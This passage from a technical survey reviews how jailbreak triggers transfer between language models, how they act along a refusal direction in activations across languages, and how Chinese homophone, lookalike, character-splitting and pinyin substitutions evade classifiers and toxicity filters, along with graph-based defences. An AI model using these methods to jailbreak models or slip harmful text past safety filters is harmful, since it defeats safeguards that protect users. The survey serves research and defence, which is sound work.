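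If shared shortcuts explain why attacks transfer between models, transfer will be limited between models trained on separately written English and Chinese datasets, because those datasets will contain different shortcuts. Large chat models might share more shortcuts because their developers draw on overlapping collections of web text, but this is only a hypothesis about their training data.

### Same answers, different internals

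Two models can share a weakness even if their activations look nothing alike. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple model that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), which is a list of numbers, and computes a score w·φ(x), where w is a list of weights.

Suppose model A represents a review as (2, 5) and uses only the first number as its score. Model B stores the same numbers in reverse order, as (5, 2), and uses only the second, so both models give the review a score of 2. If a change to the text moves A's representation to (−1, 5), it moves B's to (5, −1), and both scores fall to −1. If an attacker instead changes the activations directly, adding (−3, 0) lowers A's score to −1, but adding the same vector to B gives (2, 2), and B's score stays at 2.

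In general, let the second model have the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q. Both models then give every text the same score, so every attack on the text transfers perfectly. An attack that adds δ to the activations has the same effect on both only if w·(Qδ) = w·δ. If Q is a random rotation, the damage to the second model averages zero, and with representations of 4,096 numbers, its typical size is about 1% of the damage to the first.

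Experiments by Gupta and colleagues fit this account. Gupta's team trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Attacks on the pixels transferred well between classifiers, while attacks on the hidden layers mostly did not. For language models, the team optimised 80 embeddings that matched no real tokens and placed them in front of requests. These had almost no effect on other models, even though the other models' embeddings were the same length.

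A trigger made of real words can therefore transfer between models with very different internals, as long as the models respond to text in the same way. Real models do so only approximately. Gupta and colleagues tested text triggers on models that handle both pictures and text, and the success rate of a single trigger ranged from 0% to 100% across the models it was not built on. Transfer seemed stronger between models that shared an underlying language model.

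### The geometric hypothesis

In 2023 Subhash and colleagues proposed that a trigger works by being mapped to a particular region of a model's representation space. A string that looks like nonsense to a reader may be close in that space to sentences with a meaning the attacker wants, and the model then continues the text in line with that meaning.

They tested the idea on the smallest version of GPT-2, with the trigger that makes it write racist text. They compared this trigger with the racist text used to build it, other racist text, and sentences on unrelated subjects such as climate change. GPT-2 represents each token as 768 numbers, and they averaged these over each sentence. They then compressed the averages with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. On average, the trigger lay closer to the racist text used to build it than to the other groups, whether they compressed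 to 3 numbers or 250.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Subhash and colleagues tried three compression methods and presented the one they found most useful, and they warn that compression may give an incomplete picture. Two more triggers, one about a flat Earth and one against vaccination, also landed near the texts used to build them, but they were close to sentences that reject a flat Earth or support vaccination too. Both triggers contain words about their subjects, so their position may reflect the topic more than the harmful effect.

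Only six of the 24 possible orders of the first trigger's four words produced coherent racist text. If position in the space explains the effect, the other 18 should land farther from the racist text. That comparison would be a sharper test, but the paper does not report it. The paper also maps only GPT-2, so it cannot show that a trigger reaches corresponding regions in two models. The researchers did notice that when triggers transferred between models, those models used the same tokenisation algorithm.

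### Do similar models share weaknesses?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which gave 380 pairs. To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless requests and found each request's 100 nearest neighbours in every model's representation space. Two models count as similar if they place the same requests close together. This avoids comparing the numbers directly, which would make models A and B above look different.

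They then ran 10,329 known jailbreak inputs on every model, collected ten answers to each, and measured how well an input's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The predictions were never poor for highly similar models. For less similar models they varied widely and were sometimes just as good. The relationship was strongest among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The measure that Angell and colleagues used reflects ranking, so it can be high even if few inputs succeed on the second model, provided those inputs were the strongest on the first. A table in *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defences, gives actual success rates. Triggers built on Mistral succeeded on 69% of 100 harmful requests to Mistral itself. On 18 other models, the rate ranged from 0% for Phi-2 to 72% for NeuralChat, and was 1% for both Llama 2 and Llama 3.

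Within model families, *AnchorRep* reports a correlation of 0.78 between the similarity of two models' internal representations and the transfer of triggers between them. Leaving out one model, Hermes-2, raises it to 0.91. The paper treats Hermes-2 as a source of noise, but the model is also evidence that similar representations don't guarantee transfer. Its representations closely resemble those of the other Mistral-based models, yet Mistral's triggers succeeded on it only 12% of the time.

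### Why triggers work on some requests and not others

Much of the research on chat models uses the *refusal direction*, a direction in the activations that tracks whether a model will decline a request. To find it, researchers give the model n harmful and m harmless requests and record its activations at one layer and one token position. If the activations are a₁, …, aₙ for the harmful requests and b₁, …, b_m for the harmless ones, the direction is the difference between the two averages:

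r = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n − (b₁ + … + b_m)/m

If activations consisted of only two numbers, harmful requests might average (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), so the difference would be r = (3, 0). The farther a request's activations lie along r, the more they resemble those of requests that the model usually refuses.

Ball and colleagues used this direction to study why transfer varies so much. For four chat models (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2, Vicuna and Llama 2), they built 100 triggers for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model. They tried each trigger on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 trials per model. Some requests got past the model with many different triggers, and some triggers failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

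Triggers built on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama 3.2, the more resistant of the two models. This fits Meade and colleagues' finding that a model's refusal training matters a great deal.

One might expect a trigger to transfer best to requests with a similar meaning, but similarity of meaning turned out to matter little. The activations were far more informative. Ball and colleagues measured how strongly a request lined up with the refusal direction before they added a trigger, how far the trigger moved the activations back along that direction, and how far it moved them in other directions. The table shows how much of the variation in success each approach accounts for:

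| Model | Similarity between the two requests (%) | Activation measures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.8 | 68.8 |
| Llama 2 | 3.5 | 59.2 |
| Vicuna | 0.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.8 | 19.4 |

Movement back along the refusal direction had the strongest link with success in every model except Vicuna. When this movement was considered alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. The same increase in similarity of meaning multiplied them by at most 1.9.

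These are correlations, and the strongest is partly expected, because a model usually answers when its activations no longer resemble those of refused requests. The result shows where in the model successful triggers act, but not why a string built for one request has the same effect on another. The evidence on transfer between models is weaker. The activation measures accounted for 35% of the variation in success when triggers moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. In the opposite direction, triggers succeeded so rarely that no measure had a statistically significant effect.

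### The refusal direction across languages

If successful triggers act along the refusal direction, it matters whether that direction is the same in every language. In the two-number example, English requests gave r = (3, 0). Suppose harmful Chinese requests average (3, 5) and harmless ones (1, 5). Chinese requests then lie in a different part of the space, but their refusal direction, (2, 0), points the same way as the English one. The two directions have a *cosine similarity* of 1, the maximum, while perpendicular directions have a similarity of 0. But the gap between harmful and harmless requests is smaller in Chinese, so the model separates them less clearly.

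Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found both patterns in real models. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages, including Arabic and Chinese. The refusal directions were approximately parallel across languages in versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Directions computed from English, German or Thai requests also influenced behaviour. Adding one to a model's activations made the model refuse harmful requests in other languages more often.

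The claim covers "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses reliably. The evidence for Chinese is more direct than for Arabic. Wang and colleagues computed a direction from Chinese requests and tested it in other languages, but for Arabic they tested only directions computed from other languages. Before computing any direction, they discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. The parallel directions are therefore evidence about how refusal works when it occurs, and weaker evidence about requests that a model fails to recognise as harmful.

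They used the silhouette score to measure how clearly a model separates the two kinds of request. For each request, let a be its average distance to others of its own kind and b its average distance to requests of the other kind. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all requests. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 when they overlap.

| Model | English | Chinese | German | Thai | Yoruba |
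|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that models refuse less reliably outside English because they separate harmful from harmless requests poorly. Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation well, because Llama and Qwen separate Yoruba requests more clearly than Chinese ones yet answer far more harmful requests in Yoruba. The paper gives no separation score for Arabic.

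#### The October 2026 replication

Yoruba was the only language in that study with clearly scarce resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure on a larger Qwen 2.5 model and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The last two columns show the share of harmful requests that the model answered, before and after Ivanova added the English refusal direction to its activations:

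| Language | Direction compared with English | Silhouette score | Answered before (%) | Answered after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | Closely aligned | 0.17 | 25 | 1 |
| Bashkir | Almost perpendicular | 0.05 | 88 | 41 |
| Tajik | Almost perpendicular | 0.07 | 92 | 43 |

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. Directions computed from English and Belarusian affected refusals in most of the languages tested, but those computed from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. Part of the mismatch comes from comparing the languages at layer 30, since the Bashkir signal aligned best with English at about layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik signal at about layers 20 to 25.

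The replication covers one model and includes no new test of Arabic or Chinese. Ivanova is not a native speaker of the three languages tested and checked the translations through knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. Models refuse far more reliably in Arabic and Chinese than in Bashkir or Tajik, so Arabic and Chinese probably belong near the English end of the scale. That inference is safer for standard Arabic than for its dialects, which neither study tested.

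#### More than one direction

Other measurements suggest that describing refusal with a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime or declining a question that lacks necessary information. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Although the directions differed, adding any of them increased refusals by similar amounts.

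Recognising harm may also be a separate step from refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares English with five Indian languages in one model. The directions that distinguish harmful from harmless requests had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.95 across these languages, but in the first 15 layers they were nearly perpendicular to the direction associated with refusing. A model can therefore represent harm similarly in two languages and still be more likely to refuse in one of them.

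*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026), which has the most direct evidence on both Arabic and Chinese, found less sharing between languages. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many simpler features. For each of eight languages, it picked the five features most closely associated with harmful answers and the five most closely associated with safe ones. How much the languages shared these features depended on the model and layer, but English was consistently the most isolated. In Llama and Qwen, the safety features lay close to features that identify the language, while in Gemma the two were largely separate.

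This doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because an average over all activations can point the same way in two languages even if the few strongest features differ. The two studies also sorted their material differently, one by whether the request was harmful and the other by whether the answer was harmful. Still, the results make it risky to infer from parallel directions that a model handles safety identically in Arabic, Chinese and English.

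### From a shared direction to a shared string

Even a perfectly shared direction would not imply a universal trigger, because an attacker who can only submit text has no direct control over activations. Suppose that a trigger has to move a model's activations at least 3 units back along the refusal direction to change its answer, and that only three triggers exist:

| Trigger | Movement on English requests | Movement on Chinese requests |
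|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

The direction is the same in both languages, and each language has a trigger that works, but no single trigger works in both. Joining the two triggers might succeed, but their effects are not guaranteed to add up.

Such uneven effects are unsurprising, because a trigger's effect depends on the text around it, and in a model's training data English words appear next to other English words far more often than next to Arabic or Chinese ones. A string of unrelated words that works because of its particular tokens also has no obvious translation. Differences in tokenisation, which reduced transfer even between English classifiers, add to the problem. Models with different training data may also respond differently to the same tokens.

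Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove more generally that adding a direction to a model's activations has zero probability of producing activations that a text could produce, under assumptions that cover common model designs. A model can receive only finitely many texts, because they have a maximum length and use a fixed set of tokens. Each text produces one set of activations, so together these are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a direction moves the activations off one of these points, and they would have to land exactly on another to match a text.

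As a rough analogy, suppose texts can reach only whole numbers. A shift of 0.37 from any of them lands on a point that no text can reach, but a nearby whole number may produce the same answer. The proof likewise rules out exact matches but does not rule out texts whose activations come close enough to change a model's behaviour. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching texts on three models and found none, but they used only two search methods. The triggers that Ball and colleagues built show that, at least in English, text can move activations far enough along the refusal direction to affect a model's behaviour.

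A direct test would add one fixed trigger to the same requests in several languages and measure how far it moves the activations in each. None of these studies did that. Ball and colleagues measured how triggers move activations but did not compare languages, while Wang and colleagues and Ivanova compared languages without testing a fixed trigger.

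## Controlled experiments in Chinese

Most of the experiments in Chinese test a type of change, such as swapping a character for another that sounds the same, and alter each text differently. They don't test one fixed trigger across languages either, but they can show whether many models share a weakness and whether an attack designed for English works in a very different script.

### What the script offers an attacker

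Chinese writing has no spaces between words. A word may be one character or several, so a program that replaces words must first work out where each one begins and ends. If it gets this wrong, it may replace only part of a word and leave nonsense.

Many Chinese characters sound alike because Mandarin has far more characters than syllables. People usually type by entering a word's pronunciation in *pinyin*, the official spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and choosing from a list of characters. People often pick the wrong one, and readers are used to correcting the mistake. Many characters also share components and look similar. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau mainly use traditional ones, which often have more strokes.

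| Kind of change | Original | Altered | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 今天 (today) | 今日 (today) | A more formal word with the same meaning |
| Homophone | 不好 (not good) | 部好 ("department good") | Both first characters sound like *bù* |
| Lookalike | 没吃 (haven't tasted) | 投吃 ("throw tasted") | The first characters share their right-hand part |
| Splitting | 树 (tree) | 木又寸 | The three parts of one character stand as three characters |
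| Traditional form | 乐 (happiness) | 樂 | Same word and sound, older form |
| Pinyin | 巴黎 (Paris) | ba黎 | Latin letters spell the first character |
| Other script | 加 (add) | カロ | Two Japanese characters resemble the parts 力 and 口 |

A typical Chinese BERT model treats every character as a separate token. A reader can easily see that 部好 is a typo for 不好 ("not good"), but the model receives a token with a different embedding in place of the word "not".

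Normalisation works well against only some of these changes. A converter can turn traditional characters into simplified ones before the text reaches the model, which removes that attack almost completely. It cannot reverse homophone substitutions in the same way, because 部 is an ordinary character and only the context shows that the writer meant 不.

Attackers can also chain several steps together. Huang and Chen (2024), in *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems*, replace 幼稚 ("naive") with 拿衣服 (*ná yī fú*, "take clothes"), which sounds roughly like the English word "naive". A reader has to know some English and guess from the context, so such changes are harder for both people and software to undo than a simple typing error.

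### Attacks from 2019 to 2022

Early Chinese attacks used one or two of these features at a time. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* describes a 2019 attack that ranked words by importance and replaced them with homophones, and a 2020 attack that used traditional characters and pinyin instead. In *Argot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) combined changes based on sound and shape with methods taken from English. They noted that nobody had yet studied whether English attacks could carry over to a language such as Chinese.

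Another early study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers* (2020), swapped single characters and found that BERT classifiers were not robust to white-box or black-box attacks. Such swaps often replace part of a longer word, which makes the sentence read badly.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces*, tried to avoid this problem without a separate program for finding words. They built a vocabulary of 60,000 "pieces", strings of characters that often occur together. About 9% of the pieces are single characters, 44% have two characters and most of the rest are longer phrases. They trained a BERT-sized model to predict pieces and used its 12 best predictions at each position as possible replacements. For 今天 ("today"), these include the synonym 今日, the longer 今天的 ("today's") and the shorter 今 ("now").

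The rest is the two-step attack known from TextFooler, with pieces in place of words. Li and colleagues compared it with replacing characters and whole words, using 200 texts from each of four datasets and BERT as the victim:

| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | After character attack (%) | After word attack (%) | After piece attack (%) | Fluency, character attack (1–5) | Fluency, piece attack (1–5) |
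|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IflyTek, 119 text types | 60.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Weibo posts, 8 emotions | 92.0 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Sogou, 12 text types | 93.5 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Court decisions, 34 types | 93.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Replacing pieces gave more fluent texts but slightly fewer successes. Many of the differences are tiny, since two percentage points is only four texts. All three attacks did severe damage, and human judges still accepted the original label for 88% to 97% of the altered texts. However, a text's meaning can change even when its original label still fits. In one court record, the attack changed "injured" to "seriously injured", and the classifier's label changed from intentional injury to drunk driving. The new label is clearly wrong, but the altered record also describes a more serious injury.

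#### SemAttack

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws replacements from three sources. The first is characters that look or sound similar, from a list of more than 9,000 common characters. The second is synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. The third is a token's nearest neighbours in a collection of BERT embeddings, which holds each common token's embedding in up to 100 Wikipedia sentences. These neighbours depend on context, so the English word "experienced" has "skilled" as a neighbour in one sentence and "encountered" in another.

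The search has white-box access and starts by shifting the embeddings, not by trying replacements one at a time. It looks for the shift e* that minimises

‖e*‖ + c · g(x′)

The first term keeps the shift small. The second, g(x′), falls as the classifier's output moves away from the correct answer, and c sets the relative weight of the two terms. The search then picks the permitted replacement closest to the shifted embedding and repeats both steps.

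The victims were two Chinese BERT classifiers, one for 14 news topics and one for 11 categories of finance text on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. For the black-box test, the researchers trained a copy to imitate the victim, attacked the copy and submitted the resulting texts to the victim. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Source of replacements | News, white-box | News, black-box | Finance, white-box | Finance, black-box |
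|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar look or sound | 96.6 | 52.3 | 86.0 | 49.4 |
| WordNet synonyms | 15.6 | 8.4 | 32.8 | 19.5 |
| BERT neighbours | 95.0 | 55.9 | 96.8 | 51.8 |
| All three | 99.0 | 58.6 | 98.7 | 54.5 |

With all three sources, the white-box attack succeeded on nearly all texts and changed about two characters per news title. The black-box success rates were more than 40 percentage points lower, even though the copy had learned directly from the victim. An attacker without such a copy would probably do even worse.

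People classified the altered news texts correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the originals. The test was easy because they chose between only two labels, the correct one and the attacker's. Five judges per sentence rated the language of the altered texts 3.8 out of 5 on average, almost the same as for HotFlip, an adapted English attack.

### Adapting English word attacks

*SemAttack* left TextFooler out of its Chinese comparison on the grounds that Chinese lacked the necessary language tools. A year later *Expanding Scope*, by Liu, Cai and Qi, showed that replacements were available. It kept the two-step procedure and replaced the tools. The program Jieba splits the text into words, and the attack changes each word at most once. An optional filter uses a multilingual sentence encoder to reject texts whose similarity to the original is 0.9 or less.

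The attack replaces one word at a time because there are too many combinations to test them all. A text with n words and S possible replacements for each has (S + 1)ⁿ − 1 altered versions, so ten words with five replacements each give about 60 million.

Two of the four kinds of replacement follow English attacks. One uses the five closest words from HowNet, a Chinese dictionary that breaks meanings down into basic units, and the other uses a multilingual language model's predictions for the hidden word. The remaining two are specific to Chinese and substitute characters that have the same pinyin or share a component. A combined attack tries all four on each word.

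The researchers attacked 500 texts from each of two datasets. The first contains online shopping reviews, and the victim was a BERT model that labelled them positive or negative with 89.8% accuracy. The second contains news texts, and the victim was a RoBERTa model, a later variant of BERT, with 89.7% accuracy. The paper calls the second task entailment, but its labels are news topics such as sports, culture and finance, so it tests topic classification.

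| Replacement | Reviews, no filter (%) | Reviews, with filter (%) | "Entailment", no filter (%) | "Entailment", with filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet synonyms | 81.20 | 56.49 | 74.94 | 75.00 |
| Language model predictions | 53.67 | 48.03 | 75.40 | 75.79 |
| Homophones | 74.14 | 49.57 | 86.21 | 86.21 |
| Lookalikes | 43.21 | 31.02 | 60.23 | 59.81 |
| Combined | 96.00 | 87.50 | 98.16 | 98.02 |

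The paper's headline success rates, 96.00% and 98.16%, are for the combined attack without the similarity filter. The filter lowered the rate to 87.50% on reviews but made almost no difference on news, so it must have rejected few changes there. The combined attack changed 32% to 41% of the words, compared with 17% for TextFooler on short English reviews.

Four volunteers rated 30 examples from each attack, all made with the filter on, from 1 to 5. "Consistency" is how well the original label still fits the altered text:

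| Replacement | Consistency, reviews | Fluency, reviews | Consistency, news | Fluency, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet synonyms | 2.94 | 2.69 | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| Language model predictions | 3.41 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 3.90 |
| Homophones | 4.44 | 4.31 | 4.43 | 3.57 |
| Lookalikes | 3.75 | 3.31 | 3.90 | 3.73 |
| Combined | 3.13 | 2.94 | 2.97 | 3.43 |

These ratings matter as much as the success rates because, with consistency near 3, many of the combined attack's successes may not be adversarial examples. In one hotel review, the language model's replacement turned "there is no Wi-Fi" into "uses Wi-Fi", removing one of the guest's complaints. Liu and colleagues found that common synonyms rarely mislead the victim models, so a successful synonym attack tends to rely on odd or distant ones. Homophones, by contrast, let the reader recover the original word exactly. They fail mainly when a character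 has several pronunciations and the program picks the wrong one.

Replacing certain characters almost always changed the prediction. For example, replacing 不 ("not") with 部 or a lookalike often switched a review's predicted sentiment from negative to positive. These replacements are the closest the study comes to an input-universal attack, but they can work only on texts that contain the characters.

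For adversarial training, the researchers attacked 1,000 training reviews and trained the BERT model further on the successful examples. The combined attack's success rate fell from 87.50% to 60.34% with the filter and from 96.00% to 77.75% without it. The paper's largest reported improvement, 49.32%, is the relative reduction for lookalikes with the filter, whose success rate fell from 31.02% to 15.72%, or about 15 percentage points. The defence helped against every kind of change, but the strongest attack still succeeded on most reviews.

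### Homophones and emoji in offensive language

Review classifiers are convenient to test, but people who disguise Chinese text usually want to get offensive language past a filter. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a controlled version of this task, *ToxiCloakCN*, from 4,582 online sentences, half of them offensive. They replaced about 30% of the characters in each sentence with homophones or emoji. Where no emoji had the right meaning, a program chose one whose name sounded like the original word. They made these changes without querying the models they wanted to mislead.

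The scores below are macro F1 for Chinese instructions. Macro F1 averages performance on the offensive and harmless labels and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o received no extra training, while the other three models were trained on a separate Chinese dataset of offensive language.

| Model | Unaltered | Homophones | Emoji | Homophones, with pinyin added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
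| Qwen1.5 | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 | 0.649 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 | 0.651 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 | 0.741 |

Every model did worse on the disguised sentences, by a modest 0.02 to 0.07. GPT-4o did best in every condition. In a few examples the researchers examined closely, it gave the right label for the wrong reason, while two people who use Chinese social media could reconstruct the sentences.

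The last column shows the effect of adding pinyin, which should help a model recover the original word because a homophone has the same pinyin. Instead, the scores of the three smaller models fell further. GPT-4o's score on homophones rose by 0.014, although Xiao and colleagues write that performance fell for every model. Its score on unaltered sentences fell by 0.033, so adding pinyin still did not help it overall.

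In another test, the models received only pinyin. This is a form of normalisation, and the three smaller models scored exactly the same on the original and altered sentences, as the theory predicts. But pinyin discards the information that distinguishes homophones, and these models' scores on all sentences fell to between 0.61 and 0.64. GPT-4o's two scores differed by 0.018, even though its input should have been the same both times, so its gain of 0.014 from added pinyin may be noise.

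### Tests on newer models

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, tested eight kinds of change on nine models. They altered the offensive words in about 2,500 sentences and discarded results that people found hard to read, which left 20,087 altered sentences. This table gives the share of offensive sentences that four of the models detected, with Chinese instructions:

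| Change | o3-mini (%) | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) | Qwen-turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 90.6 |
| Traditional characters | 92.1 | 93.7 | 82.4 | 94.9 |
| Full pinyin | 80.7 | 88.6 | 74.5 | 94.0 |
| Lookalikes | 67.7 | 66.5 | 59.6 | 85.9 |
| Splitting | 67.3 | 74.2 | 56.0 | 83.0 |
| First letters of the pinyin | 57.1 | 55.7 | 41.7 | 79.1 |
| Homophones | 48.6 | 49.0 | 39.0 | 68.1 |

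Homophones lowered detection in all nine models, by 23 to 44 percentage points. Models from Chinese companies had no clear advantage over American ones. Traditional characters barely lowered detection, presumably because models learn from plenty of text in both forms. Writing only the first letter of each syllable lowered it much more than writing full pinyin, as expected, since it gives less information. For example, "sr" can stand for 生日 ("birthday") or many other words.

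GPT-4o detected more offensive sentences in traditional characters than in the original ones, perhaps because it treated the unusual spelling as a warning sign. A detection rate can therefore rise without better understanding, as it also did when Yang and colleagues tried to repair the weakness. Training GPT-4o-mini further on only ten altered sentences raised its detection of split characters from 59% to 98%, but the share of harmless sentences it flagged rose from 3% to 31%. Putting ten worked examples in the instructions raised detection to 87% with few extra false alarms. Even so, the model had misunderstood the altered text in 73% of the split-character cases that the researchers checked.

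#### The September 2026 benchmark

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. They changed only the shapes of characters, by splitting them or replacing their parts with similar symbols from other scripts. They selected changes that people could undo, and two annotators recovered 99% of the original characters without context.

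In 176,916 comparisons between an original and an altered text, the models preserved 75.7% of their correct decisions after the text was altered. The share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Models from 2026 are therefore still vulnerable to altered text.

The 75.7% figure makes the effect look larger than it is, because overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points. On a smaller, more carefully balanced part of the benchmark, the models were about 65% accurate before any change. If that holds for the whole benchmark, losing a quarter of those correct answers would lower accuracy by about 16 points, so the changes must also have corrected enough wrong answers to raise it by about 11. Many of these texts are borderline, and the annotators often disagreed before settling on labels, so some of the reversals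 are probably unstable answers to difficult cases.

The position of the change has a clearer effect. The researchers marked the words that decide each label, such as an insult or the name of a group. Changing only those words left 77.3% of correct decisions intact. Changing only the surrounding text still altered some decisions but left 81.6% intact, while changing both left 68.3%.

When the models were warned about disguised characters, the share of their correct decisions that stayed correct rose by only one or two percentage points. Showing the text as an image, a defence that Boucher and colleagues had explored for encoding attacks, helped with symbols from other scripts but made split characters harder to read. In an image, a split character still looks like two or three separate ones.

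These results do not show that models improved between 2025 and 2026, even though the average losses are smaller. The two studies used different labels and selected texts differently, and *SinoGlyphBench* did not test homophones, the most damaging change in the 2025 study.

### Defences that use sound and shape

A model that receives only a character's identity has to learn separately that 不 and 部 sound alike. In *RoCBert*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) gave a Chinese BERT model information about each character's sound and appearance as well as its meaning. They trained it on original and altered versions of texts, rewarding it for treating the two alike. A sample sentence on WeChatAI's *RoCBert* page spells Paris "ba黎". Across five Chinese tasks and three black-box attacks, the model did better than strong alternatives without losing performance on unaltered text.

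A later defence, CHANGE, adds a lookup step. Xiong, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration*, built a graph that links characters by sound, shape or pinyin spelling. Take a delivery notice in which 快递 ("parcel delivery") has become 筷递 ("chopstick delivery"). The defence works in three steps:

1. A language model finds the characters that are least likely in their context, such as 筷.
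2. The graph supplies characters that the writer may have meant, including 快.
3. The program adds these candidates to the end of the sentence, with a note on how each is related to the suspicious character. A restriction on the model's attention links each candidate only to that character, so a wrong candidate does little damage to the rest.

Extra training teaches the model to identify which characters are altered, how they were altered and what the originals were. The table gives F1 scores in percent for sorting news titles and for judging whether two questions mean the same thing. One attack takes its replacements from the defence's own graph, and the other is *Argot*:

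| Model | Titles, unaltered | Titles, graph attack | Titles, Argot | Questions, unaltered | Questions, graph attack | Questions, Argot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese BERT | 54.0 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 59.4 |
| Chinese BERT with CHANGE | 54.3 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 69.5 | 68.0 | 62.7 |
| RoCBert | 56.2 | 54.9 | 51.8 | 70.4 | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| RoCBert with CHANGE | 57.1 | 56.9 | 54.2 | 69.9 | 69.1 | 63.0 |

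CHANGE improved both models under both attacks and barely affected their scores on ordinary text. Argot is the fairer test, because the graph attack uses only replacements that the defence already covers. On question matching, CHANGE reduced the drop in Chinese BERT's score from 4.5 points to 1.5 under the graph attack, but only from 9.5 to 6.8 under Argot. On a set of real messages in which 90% of the toxic ones were disguised, CHANGE raised Chinese BERT's F1 score from 82.8 to 85.9.

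Researchers are still developing the idea. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025), for instance, combines a graph of homophones with a list of toxic words. All of these defences depend on knowledge of Chinese characters, and Xiong and colleagues warn that theirs would need changes and new tests for another language.

### Tibetan needs different methods

Research on Chinese does not cover the other languages of China. Tibetan, for example, has an alphabet of 30 consonants and four vowels. Its letters form syllables separated by a small mark called a *tsheg*, and a word has one or more syllables. Chinese tables of homophones or character components therefore don't work for Tibetan, and the natural unit for an attack to replace is also different.

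*Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* replaced syllables with others whose embeddings were within 45 degrees of the originals. It took 7,652 syllables from a public collection of embeddings, after removing entries such as "MP3" and "PNG". The attack targeted two sizes of CINO, a model for Chinese and several minority languages, trained to classify Tibetan news titles, news documents and the sentiment of short texts.

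The attack success rates ranged from 64% to 76%, and the larger model was not consistently more robust. These rates appear to include texts that the model had already misclassified, because the method counts any changed label as a success. The drop in accuracy, 22 to 39 points, is a safer measure of the damage. The study assessed the quality of the altered texts by counting changed syllables, so it does not show how many still made sense to Tibetan readers.

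The study also found that a public Tibetan news dataset had spaces where the tsheg marks belonged, and that earlier researchers had removed the spaces without restoring the marks. Putting the marks back raised both models' accuracy on unattacked titles and documents. CINO also covers Mongolian, Uyghur, Kazakh and Zhuang, but the study did not test attacks in those languages.

### Borrowed methods and Chinese ones

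Most of these attacks use a search procedure developed for English. An attack that uses HowNet synonyms is essentially TextFooler with a new dictionary. Its substitutions often change the meaning of the text, a problem that is worse here than in TextFooler.

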